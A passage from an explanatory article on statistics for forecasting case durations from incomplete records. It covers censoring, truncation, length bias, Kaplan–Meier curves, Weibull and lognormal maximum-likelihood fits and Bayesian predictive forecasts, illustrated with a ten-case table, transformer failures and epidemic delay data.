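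The researchers also left out all 28 units from one manufacturer, coded MD, when estimating the parameters. The company had installed 27 of these before 1980. The estimated shape for the MD units was 0.51, which would mean that transformers become much less likely to fail as they age. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the extremely heavy truncation. They still made predictions for the MD units in service, by assigning them to the old or new group according to their design.

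Heavy truncation can't have been the only reason for dropping the group, though, because manufacturer MB's units stayed in even though 49 of the 50 were truncated. Their estimated shape of 1.54 was plausible, but with a standard error of 1.06 it was hardly better determined than the MD figure (standard error 0.50). The choice of which poorly determined estimates to believe rested on engineering knowledge. I think that's defensible, but it means the final fit isn't independent evidence that the hazard rises.

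After these decisions, 49 failures remained for the fit. Only ten of them were new designs, so the predictions for the new group were more fragile. Replacing the Weibull with a lognormal distribution barely changed the predicted number of failures among old transformers but gave a more optimistic forecast for the new ones. Moving the dividing year also affected the forecast for new transformers more than the forecast for old ones. With 1990 as the dividing year, one of the new groups had only one failure left, and its prediction intervals widened sharply. The researchers kept 1987, which gave a relatively pessimistic forecast for the new group.

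Hong and colleagues also moved the cut-off back to 1994 and compared the predicted failures up to 2007 with the actual ones. The predictions agreed reasonably well with the actual failures, but this was a weak test because they had estimated the parameters from the full data, including the failures after 1994. They explain that they had too few failures to hold any back for testing.

### Cases recorded only once they end

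Health agencies usually learn of an infection when a laboratory confirms it, and only then ask when the symptoms began. People who have symptoms but no test result yet are therefore missing from the agency's list. This is called *right truncation*, and it differs from right-censoring because the forecaster doesn't know how many cases are still running or when they started.

Park, Akhmetzhanov and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating epidemiological delay distributions for infectious diseases*, derive the likelihood term from the definition of conditional probability. Let c be the time available, from the start of the case to the cut-off. A case is on the list only if it ended within c, which has probability F(c). Among cases with the same start date, the density of a duration t on the list is therefore

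f(t)/F(c), for t up to c.

The number of cases that started on each date cancels out, so the forecaster doesn't have to estimate it. For a case that started long ago, F(c) is close to 1 and the correction hardly matters. F(c) is small for a recent case, and a short duration is then weak evidence that durations are short, because the list could not have included a recent case with a long duration.

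The ten-case table shows how much information is lost when the running cases are missing. If the list contains only the six finished cases, their available times range from 20 months for case A down to 7 for case I. With a constant hazard, the product of the six terms is highest at a mean of 22 months, compared with 6 months for the plain average and 13.3 for the full table. But the peak is almost flat, so the six durations are only about twice as probable under a mean of 22 months as under a mean of 6, and only 1.1 times as probable as under a mean of 1,000. The correction removes the bias towards short durations, but it can't recover the information in the four running cases. Finding a register of starts, if one exists, would help more than any formula.

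The same difficulty arises in real epidemics, even though they have more cases. Seaman and colleagues used a Covid-19 sample of 304 people who had died by the cut-off, on average 7.1 days after their symptoms began. Most had developed symptoms less than 20 days before the cut-off. After correction, a gamma distribution gave a mean of 19 or 36 days, depending on the method. The 36-day estimate assumed that new cases were growing by 14% a day, a published estimate, while the growth rate estimated from the sample was 11%. Across gamma and lognormal fits, the estimated share of fatal cases lasting more than 30 days ranged from 21% to 88%.

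A good fit doesn't show which of these is right. The gamma and lognormal curves differed much less over the first month, where there were data to compare them with, than in their overall estimates. As Seaman and colleagues explain, the data can determine the shape of the distribution only up to the longest available time. The proportion of cases that last longer has to come from the assumed distribution or from other evidence.

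Modeling the start dates too can get more out of such data. If an epidemic is growing at a known rate, a shortage of recent starts on the list suggests that many recent cases haven't ended yet. In the settings that Seaman and colleagues examined, ignoring this information was equivalent to discarding up to 42% of the sample when the growth rate was known, and up to 33% when it had to be estimated. But a wrong growth rate biases the estimated delay, as the Covid-19 example shows.

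For cases grouped by start date, Charniga and colleagues recommend dividing by F(c). They favour a method that treats the exact time of each event as unknown within its recorded day. Park and colleagues found that this method performed best overall in tests on simulated epidemics and on data from the Ebola epidemic in Sierra Leone, though a simpler approximation was only slightly worse.

The guidance also warns against correcting for the same bias twice. An analyst can group cases by end date and adjust for epidemic growth, or group them by start date and adjust for truncation. Both adjustments account for the same missing long delays, so applying them together makes the estimated mean too high. Charniga and colleagues advise publishing the estimate with and without the truncation adjustment, so that readers can see how much it changes the result.

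None of this helps with cases that never reach the list. *Nowcasting officially reported highly pathogenic avian influenza outbreak counts* includes a simulation in which a quarter of outbreaks are never reported. No method can recover those from the database, because the correction covers only late reports.

### Snapshots of cases under way

A list of all cases in progress today is often the easiest to obtain, but it over-represents long cases. Suppose that ten short cases, lasting 2 months each, and ten long cases, lasting 18 months each, start every month. On any day, 20 short cases and 180 long ones are in progress, so long cases make up 90% of the list but only half of all cases. The average duration is 16.4 months for cases on the list, compared with 10 months for all cases.

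Medical studies that recruit existing patients miss those who died before recruitment. *Is Dementia More Fatal Than Previously Estimated?* reports that the two-year hazard ratio for death, a measure of how much dementia raises the death rate, was about three times as high for new cases as for people diagnosed earlier. The new cases were milder, so severity can't explain the difference. A likelier explanation is that patients whose disease progressed quickly had died before they could be recruited as existing cases.

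If cases start at a steady rate, a snapshot of ages is enough to estimate the distribution. The number of cases now aged t is proportional to the share that last longer than t, so the ages have density

S(t)/m,

where m is the mean duration. The division by m matters. Take the four running cases B, E, H and J as a complete snapshot of a process that has been going on for many years. Their ages average 11 months, and with a constant hazard the likelihood is highest at a mean of 11 months. If the forecaster used S(age) alone, as for running cases on a full list, the likelihood would keep rising as the mean grew, and there would be no finite estimate.

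The formula also provides a check on the data. S(t) never rises, so a snapshot should never have markedly more old cases than young ones. Keiding and colleagues judged the pattern acceptable in only seven of their 15 household surveys. In the Colombian surveys, the number of couples hardly fell with time since moving in, which suggested that the start date was wrong or that starts had not been steady.

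A forecaster who can follow the snapshot's cases for a while doesn't need to assume that cases start at a steady rate. Each case is then left-truncated at its age on the day of the snapshot, and the terms are the same as for the old transformers. *Pseudo‐Observation Approach for Length‐Biased Cox Proportional Hazards Model* similarly treats length-biased data as left-truncated data with evenly spread entry times.

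### Which likelihood term applies

The forecaster makes the choice case by case, so one table may need several of these rows. Here t is a finished case's duration, a is its age when it came under observation, c is the time from its start to the cut-off, and m is the mean duration.

| How the case came to be on the list | Finished case | Running case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On the list from its start | f(t) | S(age) |
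| Already under way when records began | f(t)/S(a) | S(age)/S(a) |
| Added only after it ended | f(t)/F(c) | not on the list |
| In a snapshot, with no follow-up and steady starts | not on the list | S(age)/m |
| In a snapshot, with follow-up | f(t)/S(a) | S(age)/S(a) |

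## Estimating the duration distribution by maximum likelihood

All ten cases in the invented table were on the list from the day they started, so each finished case contributes f(t) to the likelihood and each running case contributes S(age). The maximum-likelihood estimate is the set of parameter values that maximizes the product of these ten terms.

### Why a running case contributes S(age)

Every case has a duration T and an available time C, measured from the start of the case to the cut-off. For case F, which started in month 8, C is 12 months. The data contain the shorter of the two times and an indicator of which one it is.

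If a case finished at t, then T was t and C was longer than t. When durations have nothing to do with start dates, that combination has probability f(t) × P(C > t). If a case is still running at age c, then C is c and T is longer than c, which has probability S(c) × g(c), where g is the density of C. The factors P(C > t) and g(c) depend only on how the starts were spread over the calendar. They don't contain the parameters of the duration distribution, so they multiply the likelihood by a constant and don't move its peak. Dropping them leaves the censored likelihood:

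L = [product of f(t) over finished cases] × [product of S(age) over running cases].

Independent censoring comes in at one point of this argument. Strictly, the term for case B is the probability that a case lasts more than 18 months given that the cut-off caught it at 18 months, and the forecaster replaces this with S(18), the probability for cases in general. (Multiplying the ten terms also assumes that the cases don't affect one another. A strike that delayed all of them at once would violate that.)

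S(18) is also the total of f over all durations above 18 months, so B's term covers every duration B could still have. The two earlier shortcuts replace S(18) with other terms. Entering B's age as its duration uses f(18), as if B had ended on the cut-off date, and dropping B uses 1, as if reaching 18 months were equally probable under every mean.

A textbook chapter, VIVA Pressbooks' *Statistical Methods in Survival Analysis*, uses f(t) = h(t) × S(t) and S(t) = exp(−H(t)) to put the logarithm of the likelihood in a simpler form:

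ln L = [sum of ln h(t) over finished cases] − [sum of H(t) over all cases],

where t is the duration of a finished case or the present age of a running one. Every case, finished or not, subtracts the cumulative hazard it has lived through, and every observed end adds the log of the hazard at that age. Raising the hazard makes the six ends more probable but makes it less probable that B has lasted 18 months. The maximum is where these two effects balance.

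### The exponential distribution

With a constant hazard, h is 1/m and H(t) is t/m. The ten-case table has six ends and 80 months of exposure, so

ln L = −6 ln(m) − 80/m.

The slope of this function with respect to m is −6/m + 80/m², which is zero when m = 80/6 = 13.3 months. For any table, the estimated mean is the exposure divided by the number of finished cases. The estimated median is 13.3 × ln(2) = 9.2 months, and the estimated 90th percentile is 13.3 × ln(10) = 30.7 months.

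The same calculation applies to the ten customer-service tickets in Jiang's slides. The five resolved tickets took 29.1 minutes in total and the other five were still open after 10 minutes each, so the estimated mean is 79.1/5 = 15.8 minutes, compared with an average of 5.8 minutes for the resolved tickets alone.

How precise is 13.3 months? Write x for 13.3/m, the estimate divided by a candidate value of the mean. The log-likelihood of that candidate falls short of the maximum by

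6 × (x − 1 − ln x).

The number of finished cases, six, determines how quickly the likelihood falls away on either side of the estimate. The four running cases do not change this, because the exposure affects only the estimate itself. The standard error is the estimate divided by the square root of the number of finished cases, here 13.3/√6 = 5.4 months, or 41% of the estimate. *1P-Exponential MLE Solution with Right Censored Data*, a test example from the software maker ReliaSoft, also has six failures and four units still running, though at quite different times. Its exposure is 1,191, so the estimated mean is 198.5, and the published variance of 6,567 gives a standard error of 81, again 41%.

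Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval from 2.7 to 24.0 months. This interval is poor because the likelihood falls more steeply towards short means than towards long ones. A better one uses the fact that twice the exposure divided by the true mean approximately follows a chi-square distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to twice the number of finished cases. For 12 degrees of freedom, 95% of the distribution lies between 4.40 and 23.34, so the interval runs from 160/23.34 = 6.9 months to 160/4.40 = 36.3 months. According to another vendor's manual, PTC's *Confidence Intervals*, this method is exact if observation stops after a predetermined number of cases have ended, and approximately correct if it stops at a predetermined time, such as a cut-off date.

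With six finished cases, the interval's upper limit is 5.3 times its lower limit, whatever the exposure, compared with 1.5 times for 100 finished cases. Adding a hundred cases that started yesterday would add about three months of exposure but no finished cases, so the estimate would move to 13.9 months and the interval's relative width would not change.

(This is an interval for the average duration. An interval for how long one case will take also has to allow for the variation between cases, so it is wider.)

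### The Kaplan–Meier curve

The exponential estimate uses only two numbers from the table, the total exposure of 80 and the 6 observed ends. It would be the same if all six cases had ended in their first month or all at 14 months, as long as the total exposure stayed the same. Kaplan and Meier's *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (1958) describes an estimate of S(t) that uses the order of the durations and assumes no particular shape for S(t).

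The idea is to break survival into steps. To last beyond month 5, a case has to get past month 2, then past month 3, then past month 5. At each age where a case ended, the forecaster counts how many cases were still under observation just before, works out the share that continued, and multiplies the shares together:

| Age (months) | Cases under observation just before | Share that continued | Estimated S | Standard error |
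| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10 | 9/10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 9 | 8/9 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 7 | 6/7 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 6 | 5/6 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 4 | 3/4 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| 11 | 3 | 2/3 | 0.29 | 0.16 |

The count drops from nine to seven between months 3 and 5 because G ended at 3 months and J reached the cut-off at 4. J is in the first two denominators because the forecaster knows it lasted past months 2 and 3. It then leaves the calculation without counting as an end, as H does at 8 months. If one case ends at the same age at which another reaches the cut-off, the convention is to count the running case as still under observation at that age.

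The curve is a series of steps, flat between observed endings. The estimated median is 9 months, where the curve first drops to 0.5 or below, close to the exponential model's median of 9.2 months.

This staircase is also a maximum-likelihood estimate. Kaplan and Meier maximized the censored likelihood over all possible distributions. The likelihood is highest when all the probability up to the last observed end sits on the observed ends, because moving any probability from between them onto an observed end can raise the likelihood. The likelihood then splits into one factor per step, and each factor is highest when the probability of continuing past that step equals the observed share of cases that continued.

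An example from Kaplan and Meier's paper shows what young cases contribute. A laboratory tests 100 items for two years; 30 survive the first year, and 15 of those survive the second. It also tests 1,000 newer items for one year, and 250 survive. The first group alone gives two-year survival of 15%. Dropping the 250 survivors of the second group but keeping its 750 deaths gives 15/850, or 1.8%, which Kaplan and Meier call absurd. Their method takes one-year survival from all 1,100 items (280/1,100 = 25.5%) and the second-year share from the 30 items that reached that year (15/30 = 50%), which gives 12.7%. The newer items make the first-year estimate much more precise but can't improve the second-year estimate.

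The old-cohort method described earlier uses only the first group. For the ten-case table, it estimated the share of cases lasting over 12 months at 2/6, or 33%, with a standard error of 19 percentage points. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is 29%, with a standard error of 16 points, because it also uses the four cases that started too recently for the cohort.

### Greenwood's formula

The standard errors in the last column come from Greenwood's formula. If n cases are under observation just before an age at which d of them end, then

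variance of S(t) ≈ S(t)² × [sum of d / (n × (n − d)) over all ends up to t].

After month 6, the sum is 1/90 + 1/72 + 1/42 + 1/30 = 0.082. Multiplying by 0.571² gives 0.027, and the square root is 0.16. Each case that ends later adds a larger term, because fewer cases remain. The case that ends at 11 months, when only three are under observation, accounts for half of the final sum.

With so few cases, the normal approximation gives a 95% interval for S after month 11 of −4% to 61%, which includes impossible negative probabilities. Software usually avoids the negative limit by calculating the interval on a logarithmic scale, but that doesn't add information. The interval for the median starts at 5 months and has no upper limit, because a survival probability of 50% is still compatible with the data at the end of the table.

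*Parametric inference for the average hazard approach in time-to-event analysis* (2026) uses simulations to illustrate how estimates that assume no particular distribution shape get worse as the cases under observation become few or run out. It proposes fitting a Weibull or a related distribution instead. The simulated durations were Weibull, so the proposed method had the right shape by construction, but real durations may have a different shape.

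### Beyond the oldest case

The oldest case in the table, B, is 18 months old and still running. The estimated curve is 0.29 at that age, and beyond it any value from 0 to 0.29 gives the same likelihood. The present curve would be the same whether E and B both ended next week or both lasted another ten years. The curve never falls to 0.10, so a forecaster can't read a 90th percentile from it.

The mean cannot be estimated either, for the same reason. It equals the area under the survival curve, and the last part of that area is missing. The area up to 18 months is 9.8 months. The remaining 29% of cases add 0.29 times their average additional duration. If they last one more year on average, the mean is 13.2 months, and if they last three more years, it is 20.0. Setting the curve to zero at 18 months would give a mean of 9.8, which assumes that every case still running at 18 months ends then.

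For such situations, Kaplan and Meier describe a suggestion by J. O. Irwin, now known as the *restricted mean*, which counts each case only up to a fixed limit. For a limit of 18 months, it is the 9.8 months just calculated. It has a narrower use than the full mean, for example to estimate how many months of work a new case will need over the next 18 months, but it requires no assumption about the tail. The exponential fit gives a restricted mean of 9.9 months, so the two methods agree almost exactly over the period covered by the data.

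### Fitting a Weibull distribution

To forecast beyond the oldest case, a forecaster has to assume a shape. The Weibull distribution adds one parameter to the exponential:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k).

The scale λ is the age by which 63% of cases have ended, and k is the shape parameter introduced with the power transformers (the hazard rises with age above 1, is constant at 1 and falls below it). With d finished cases, the censored log-likelihood is

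ln L = d ln(k) − d k ln(λ) + (k − 1) × [sum of ln t over finished cases] − [sum of (t/λ)^k over all cases].

For any given shape, the best scale satisfies

λ^k = [sum of t^k over all cases] / d.

This is the exponential formula on a stretched time axis: raise every duration and age to the power k, then divide the total by the number of finished cases. Substituting it back leaves one equation for the shape:

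1/k + [mean of ln t over finished cases] − [weighted mean of ln t over all cases, with weights t^k] = 0.

This equation has to be solved by trial and error because no formula gives k directly. Cohen (1965), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in the Weibull Distribution*, derived it for running cases of different ages and suggested trying two values of the shape k, then drawing a straight line between the results to see where it crosses zero. In the ten-case table, the left side is 0.37 at k = 1 and −0.10 at k = 1.5, so the line crosses zero at 1.39. Repeating this once or twice gives k = 1.36. The scale is then 12.4 months, the median 9.5 months, the mean 11.3 months and the 90th percentile 22.8 months.

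A shape of 1.36 means that older cases end at a higher rate than younger ones. According to the fit, about 6% of cases aged 2 months end in the following month, compared with about 12% of cases aged 18 months. But the data are also compatible with a rate that falls with age, since the 95% interval for the shape runs from about 0.6 to 2.4. By the usual criterion, this interval contains the shapes whose best log-likelihood lies within 1.92 of the maximum.

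### Two tails from the same ten cases

The exponential and Weibull fits differ by a quarter of a month at the median and by eight months at the 90th percentile. A third common choice, the *lognormal* distribution, assumes that the logarithm of the duration follows a normal distribution. Its hazard rises and then falls, so it allows for a few very long cases. Its censored likelihood has the same two kinds of term, and software maximises it just as easily.

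| | Log-likelihood | Median (months) | 90th percentile (months) | Share lasting over 36 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | −21.5 | 9.2 | 30.7 | 7% |
| Weibull | −21.2 | 9.5 | 22.8 | 1% |
| Lognormal | −20.6 | 8.8 | 28.0 | 6% |

The Weibull's log-likelihood is only about 0.4 higher than the exponential's, so the data are about 1.5 times as probable under the best Weibull as under the best exponential. The Weibull can never fit worse, because the exponential is the special case k = 1. NIST's *Trend and growth plotting (Duane plots)*, from the US standards agency's reliability handbook, includes a test for whether such an improvement is more than chance. The test statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood, here 0.74, and is compared with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. It must exceed 3.84 to reject the exponential at the 5% level. A table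 with the same pattern would need about 52 cases to reach that threshold.

Choosing the wrong distribution can make the 90% bound too low or too high. If durations are exponential with a mean of 13.3 months, the Weibull's 90% bound of 22.8 months holds only 82% of the time. If the fitted Weibull is right, the exponential's bound of 30.7 months holds 97% of the time, which is safe but may add eight months of unnecessary contingency.

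The bounds differ because they depend on the hazard at ages that none of the ten cases has reached, where the table provides no evidence. At 36 months, the hazard is 6% a month for the lognormal, 7.5% for the exponential and 16% for the Weibull.

More data help only if they include older cases. NIST's *A Weibull maximum likelihood estimation example* fits distributions to data from a test of 20 units, ten of which failed within 386 hours while the other ten were still working when the test stopped at 500. It compares the distributions by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is twice the number of parameters minus twice the log-likelihood; lower is better. The Weibull and lognormal have nearly equal AICs, 154.27 and 154.39, and similar fitted medians, 490 and 506 hours. But the 90th percentile is about 985 hours for the Weibull and about 1,620 for the lognormal. Choosing the lower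 AIC would mean accepting the Weibull's 985 hours because of a difference of 0.12 in AIC.

Cohen thought one small sample was a weak reason to give up the simpler exponential model. He calculated that for 50 complete durations drawn from an exponential distribution, a simple estimate of the Weibull shape would fall between 0.83 and 1.25 about 95% of the time. The ten-case estimate of 1.36 lies outside that range, but only six of the ten cases had finished, so much larger errors are normal.

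Knowing how cases end can be a better reason for choosing a distribution. A transformer fails as soon as the voltage breaks through its insulation at any one of many points, so its lifetime is the shortest of many possible lifetimes. Hong and colleagues note that the Weibull is one of the distributions that such minimums approach, so they had a reason to prefer it besides its slightly better fit. No comparable theory exists for court cases or building projects, so for these it is sensible to report the 90th percentile under two or three distributions. Hong and colleagues also warn that uncertainty about the model can outweigh sampling error, especially in large samples, where the confidence intervals from any single distribution become narrow.

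### Adding case features

Cases often differ in features known at the start, such as the type of offence or the size of a project. A regression model lets the scale depend on these features, usually through ln(λ) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ and so on, while all cases share one shape. Each case then has its own f and S, and the likelihood is still the product of f for finished cases and S for running ones. Each one-unit increase in a feature with coefficient b multiplies the typical duration by exp(b). Hong and colleagues estimated a scale of 127 years for old transformers with natural oil flow and forced outside cooling, and 93 years for those with forced oil flow as well, a factor of 0.73. The 95% intervals, 86 to 187 years and 64 to 134, overlap widely. Adding the manufacturer and the type of insulation did not improve the fit enough to justify the extra coefficients. Such models need many cases.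 In simulations with five families of distributions, *Parametric modal regression for right-censored positive responses* (2026) found substantial errors with 25 cases. With 400, the typical error of most coefficients was below 0.05, even when a quarter of the durations were censored.

### Software

The standard tools are the survival package in R and the lifelines package in Python. Commercial packages such as SAS and Stata have equivalent commands. In R, the whole analysis of the ten cases takes a few lines:

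```
library(survival)
months <- c(2, 3, 5, 6, 9, 11, 4, 8, 14, 18)
ended  <- c(1, 1, 1, 1, 1,  1, 0, 0,  0,  0)

summary(survfit(Surv(months, ended) ~ 1))
survreg(Surv(months, ended) ~ 1, dist = "exponential")
survreg(Surv(months, ended) ~ 1, dist = "weibull")
survreg(Surv(months, ended) ~ 1, dist = "lognormal")
```

The second column must be 1 for a finished case and 0 for a running one. Reversing the codes produces no error message, but the exponential mean becomes 80/4 = 20 months. Comparing the fitted mean with exposure divided by the number of finished cases reveals the mistake. For the Weibull, survreg's "scale" is 1/k, here 0.73, and its intercept is ln(λ), here 2.52.

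### When few cases have finished

If no case has finished, the exponential likelihood is exp(−exposure/m). It keeps rising towards 1 as m grows, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of the mean is infinite. Moving the cut-off for the ten cases back in time shows how the estimate develops from there:

| Cut-off (month) | Finished | Running | Exposure (months) | Estimated mean (months) | Approximate 95% interval (months) |
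| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 7 | infinite | above 2.3 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 10.0 | 2.7–395 |
| 12 | 2 | 6 | 40 | 20.0 | 7.2–165 |
| 14 | 4 | 5 | 52 | 13.0 | 5.9–48 |
| 20 | 6 | 4 | 80 | 13.3 | 6.9–36 |

For the first row, the forecaster can give only a lower limit on the mean. A mean of 2.3 months would leave a 5% chance of seeing no ends in 7 months of exposure, and a shorter mean would make that less likely. PTC's *Zero Failure Calculations* mentions that people often use the 50% version of this limit as a point estimate. Here that would be 7/ln(2) = 10.1 months, the mean at which there is a 50% chance of seeing no ends so far. The manual advises interpreting this figure very carefully because it depends on the choice of 50%.

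A Weibull fit needs even more finished cases, because it has to estimate the shape as well. If only one case has finished and it lasted longer than every running case has so far, the estimated shape is infinite, which implies that every case takes exactly as long as that one did. With more finished cases the estimate is finite, but it tends to be too high. At the cut-offs in months 12, 14 and 20, the estimated shapes for the ten cases are 1.74, 1.51 and 1.36. Simulations can show whether that decline is due to bias or chance, which can't be determined from one table.

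Makalic and Schmidt (2022), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of the Weibull distribution with reduced bias*, simulated 100,000 samples for each of many settings. With complete data and a true shape of 1, the average estimate was 1.17 for samples of ten, 1.08 for samples of 20 and 1.03 for samples of 50. With samples of 20 and one fixed observation limit for every case, the averages were:

| Share of cases finished | Average estimated shape (true value 1) |
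| --- | --- |
| 90% | 1.06 |
| 70% | 1.07 |
| 50% | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.23 |

The last row has six finished cases on average, the same number as the ten-case table. (The paper reports almost the same biases for censored samples of ten as for samples of 20. By its own formula, halving the sample should roughly double the bias, so those rows are probably mislabelled.) *Asymptotic theory and first-order bias of the Wallace–Freeman estimator* (2026) confirms by simulation that the bias grows roughly in proportion to the true shape, so the bias is best treated as a percentage of the true shape.

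Overestimating the shape makes the tail too short and the upper bounds too low. Makalic and Schmidt describe a simple correction by Yang and Xie. It multiplies the equation for the shape by d, the number of finished cases, and then replaces d/k with (d − 1)/k. In the simulations with 20 cases, half of them finished, this reduced the bias in the shape from 0.109 to 0.008. For the ten-case table, it lowers the shape from 1.36 to 1.21 and raises the 90th percentile from 22.8 to 25.3 months. Makalic and Schmidt's own correction was usually a little more accurate, but its formula is longer.

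NIST warns that maximum-likelihood estimates can be heavily biased with fewer than five failures, and sometimes with fewer than ten. Having many running cases doesn't compensate for this. *Specifying Prior Distributions in Reliability Applications* (Tian, Lewis-Beck and colleagues, 2022) discusses 1,703 aircraft-engine bearing cages, six of which had fractured. The design requirement was that no more than 10% should fail within 8,000 hours. A Weibull fit gave a 95% interval of 2.6% to 99.99% for the share failing within that time, so the data could not show whether the design needed changing.

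Their other example had even fewer failures. The US Navy had fired 1,940 missiles from its stock, and three of the rocket motors had failed at launch. Nobody knew when the three had become defective, only that it was before launch. The estimated Weibull shape was 8.1, which would mean that the hazard rises with roughly the seventh power of age and that most of the remaining stock would soon be dangerous. Tian and colleagues found 8.1 surprisingly high because the shape is below 4 for most ways equipment fails in use. Maximum likelihood does not use that kind of experience, but a Bayesian analysis can include it as a prior distribution.

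## Bayesian estimation and where it differs

A Bayesian analysis adds background knowledge to the data without changing the likelihood. A finished case still contributes f(t) and a running case still contributes S(age). The forecaster multiplies the product of these terms by a *prior distribution*, which states how plausible each parameter value was before the data came in, and rescales the result so that the total probability is 1:

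posterior ∝ prior × likelihood,

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Maximum likelihood takes the parameter values at the peak of the likelihood and bases the forecast on those alone. A Bayesian forecaster keeps the whole posterior distribution and averages the forecast over it.

### A constant hazard with a gamma prior

With a constant hazard h, the likelihood of the ten-case table is h⁶ × exp(−80h), from six ends and 80 months of exposure. A convenient prior is the gamma(a, b) distribution, whose density is proportional to

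h^(a−1) × exp(−bh).

Multiplying the two gives h^(a+6−1) × exp(−(b+80)h), which is another gamma distribution. For any table, the posterior is therefore

gamma(a + finished cases, b + exposure).

A gamma(a, b) prior works like earlier data in which *a* cases ended during *b* months of exposure. A gamma(2, 20) prior therefore adds two endings and 20 months. Its mean hazard is a/b = 0.1 per month, with a standard deviation of √a/b = 0.07. The ten cases in the table contribute six endings and 80 months, which makes the posterior mean hazard 8/100 = 0.08 per month. This is the average of the prior's 0.1 and the table's 0.075, weighted by their 20 and 80 months of exposure.

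*Bayesian Analysis of Rates*, a textbook chapter, applies this calculation to the waits between earthquakes in Southern California. Its gamma(4, 3) prior has a mean of 1.33 earthquakes per hour. After a single wait of 3.2 hours, the posterior mean is 0.81 per hour, whereas the maximum-likelihood estimate is 0.31. After 100 waits totalling 63 hours, the prior has little effect on the estimate: the posterior mean is 1.57 and the maximum-likelihood estimate is 1.59.

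A forecaster with no older record may want to set a and b to zero, which makes the prior proportional to 1/h. This prior gives the same weight to hazards between 0.01 and 0.02 as to hazards between 0.1 and 0.2. It is *improper*, meaning that its total probability is infinite, but the posterior is proper once at least one case has finished. For the ten cases, the posterior is gamma(6, 80), and the central 95% interval for the mean duration is 6.9 to 36.3 months, identical to the chi-square interval calculated earlier.

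### From the posterior to a forecast

If the forecaster knew h, a new case would last longer than t with probability exp(−ht). Averaging this over a gamma(A, B) posterior gives

P(T > t) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−ht) × [B^A/Γ(A)] × h^(A−1) × exp(−Bh) dh.

The two exponentials combine into exp(−(B + t)h), so the integrand is a gamma density with B + t in place of B, apart from its constant. The integral of h^(A−1) × exp(−(B + t)h) is Γ(A)/(B + t)^A. The gamma function Γ(A) cancels, leaving

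P(T > t) = (B/(B + t))^A.

This is the *predictive distribution*, a forecast that allows for both uncertainty about the hazard and variation between cases. A new case exceeds a duration of B × (q^(−1/A) − 1) with probability q, and the mean duration is B/(A − 1) if A is greater than 1. A *plug-in forecast* instead treats the estimated mean of 13.3 months as exact.

| Forecast for a new case (months) | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | Mean |
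| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plug-in | 9.2 | 30.7 | 61.4 | 13.3 |
| Predictive, 1/h prior: gamma(6, 80) | 9.8 | 37.4 | 92.4 | 16.0 |
| Predictive, gamma(2, 20) prior: gamma(8, 100) | 9.1 | 33.4 | 77.8 | 14.3 |

With the 1/h prior, the predictive median is 6% longer than the plug-in median, but the 90th percentile is 22% longer and the 99th is 50% longer. The difference grows because very long durations are most likely if the true hazard is lower than the estimate, a possibility the plug-in forecast leaves out. Under the predictive distribution, a new case has a 14% chance of outlasting the plug-in "90%" bound of 30.7 months.

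The gamma(2, 20) prior lowers the 90th percentile by four months because its two imaginary cases ended after a total of 20 months, a faster rate than in the table. Neither adjustment would matter much with more data. With 60 ends in 800 months, the 1/h prior gives a 90th percentile of 31.3 months, compared with 30.7 for the plug-in forecast.

### When no case has finished

Suppose B, E, H and J were the only cases that had ever started. None has ended in their combined 44 months of exposure, so the likelihood is exp(−44h) and the maximum-likelihood estimate of the mean duration is infinite.

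The 1/h prior doesn't solve this problem, because the product of prior and likelihood, exp(−44h)/h, rises so steeply near zero that the area under it is infinite, and there is no valid posterior. A gamma(2, 20) prior gives a valid posterior, gamma(2, 64), with a predictive median of 64 × (√2 − 1) = 26.5 months.

That figure depends heavily on the prior. Each of the three gamma priors in the next table has a mean hazard of 0.1 per month, but they differ in how much weight they carry:

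| Prior | All ten cases: median, 90th percentile (months) | Four running cases only: median, 90th percentile (months) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gamma(1, 10) | 9.4, 35.1 | 54.0, 486 |
| gamma(2, 20) | 9.1, 33.4 | 26.5, 138 |
| gamma(4, 40) | 8.6, 31.1 | 15.9, 65 |

The choice among these priors changes the median by less than a month when six cases have finished, but by a factor of more than three when none have. A forecast made before any case has finished should therefore include its prior, and preferably the results under a weaker and a stronger one.

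Many people who have no opinion about the gamma prior's parameters, a and b, can still give a range for the hazard. *A Bayesian Zero-Failure (BAZE) Reliability Demonstration Testing Procedure*, which deals with safety components in nuclear reactors, fits the gamma prior to percentiles of the failure rate. A forecaster who prefers to give a mean and a standard deviation can set b = mean/variance and a = mean × b.

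### The time-invariant version of Laplace's rule

Some forecasters will know the predictive formula from another setting. Laplace's rule of succession says that after S successes in T trials, the probability of success in the next trial is (S + 1)/(T + 2). Sevilla and Erdil (2022) point out in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* that the rule gives inconsistent answers when there are no natural trials. Suppose a region has had no earthquakes for a decade. If a decade is one trial, the chance of another quiet decade is 2/3. If each year is a trial, the chance is 11/21, or 52%, and it approaches 50% as the trials get shorter.

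They replace the trials with a constant rate, and choose the 1/rate prior because it gives the same answer whether time is in days or years. The probability of no event in the next t years, after S events in T years, is then

(1 + t/T)^(−S).

This is the predictive survival function above, with T as the exposure and S as the number of finished cases.

If S is zero, the formula gives a probability of 1 that nothing will ever happen, a result that Sevilla and Erdil call absurd. They add one virtual event, which changes the exponent to −1. They recommend doing this for every record with a fixed observation period, making the exponent −(S + 1), because otherwise the forecast would be the same after no events as after one.

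Adding the virtual event is equivalent to replacing the 1/h prior with one that is flat in h. For the ten-case table, the posterior becomes gamma(7, 80), with a predictive median of 8.3 months and a 90th percentile of 31.2. The 90th percentiles under the two supposedly neutral priors therefore differ by six months. For the four running cases alone, adding the event gives a median of 44 months, equal to the exposure, and a 90th percentile of 396.

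The exponent changes again if the observation period starts with the first event. For example, a list of great pandemics may begin with the Antonine Plague of the second century only because nobody knows how complete earlier records are. Since the period was defined to start with that event, the event is no evidence about the rate. Sevilla and Erdil remove it from the count and keep the virtual event, so the exponent is −S.

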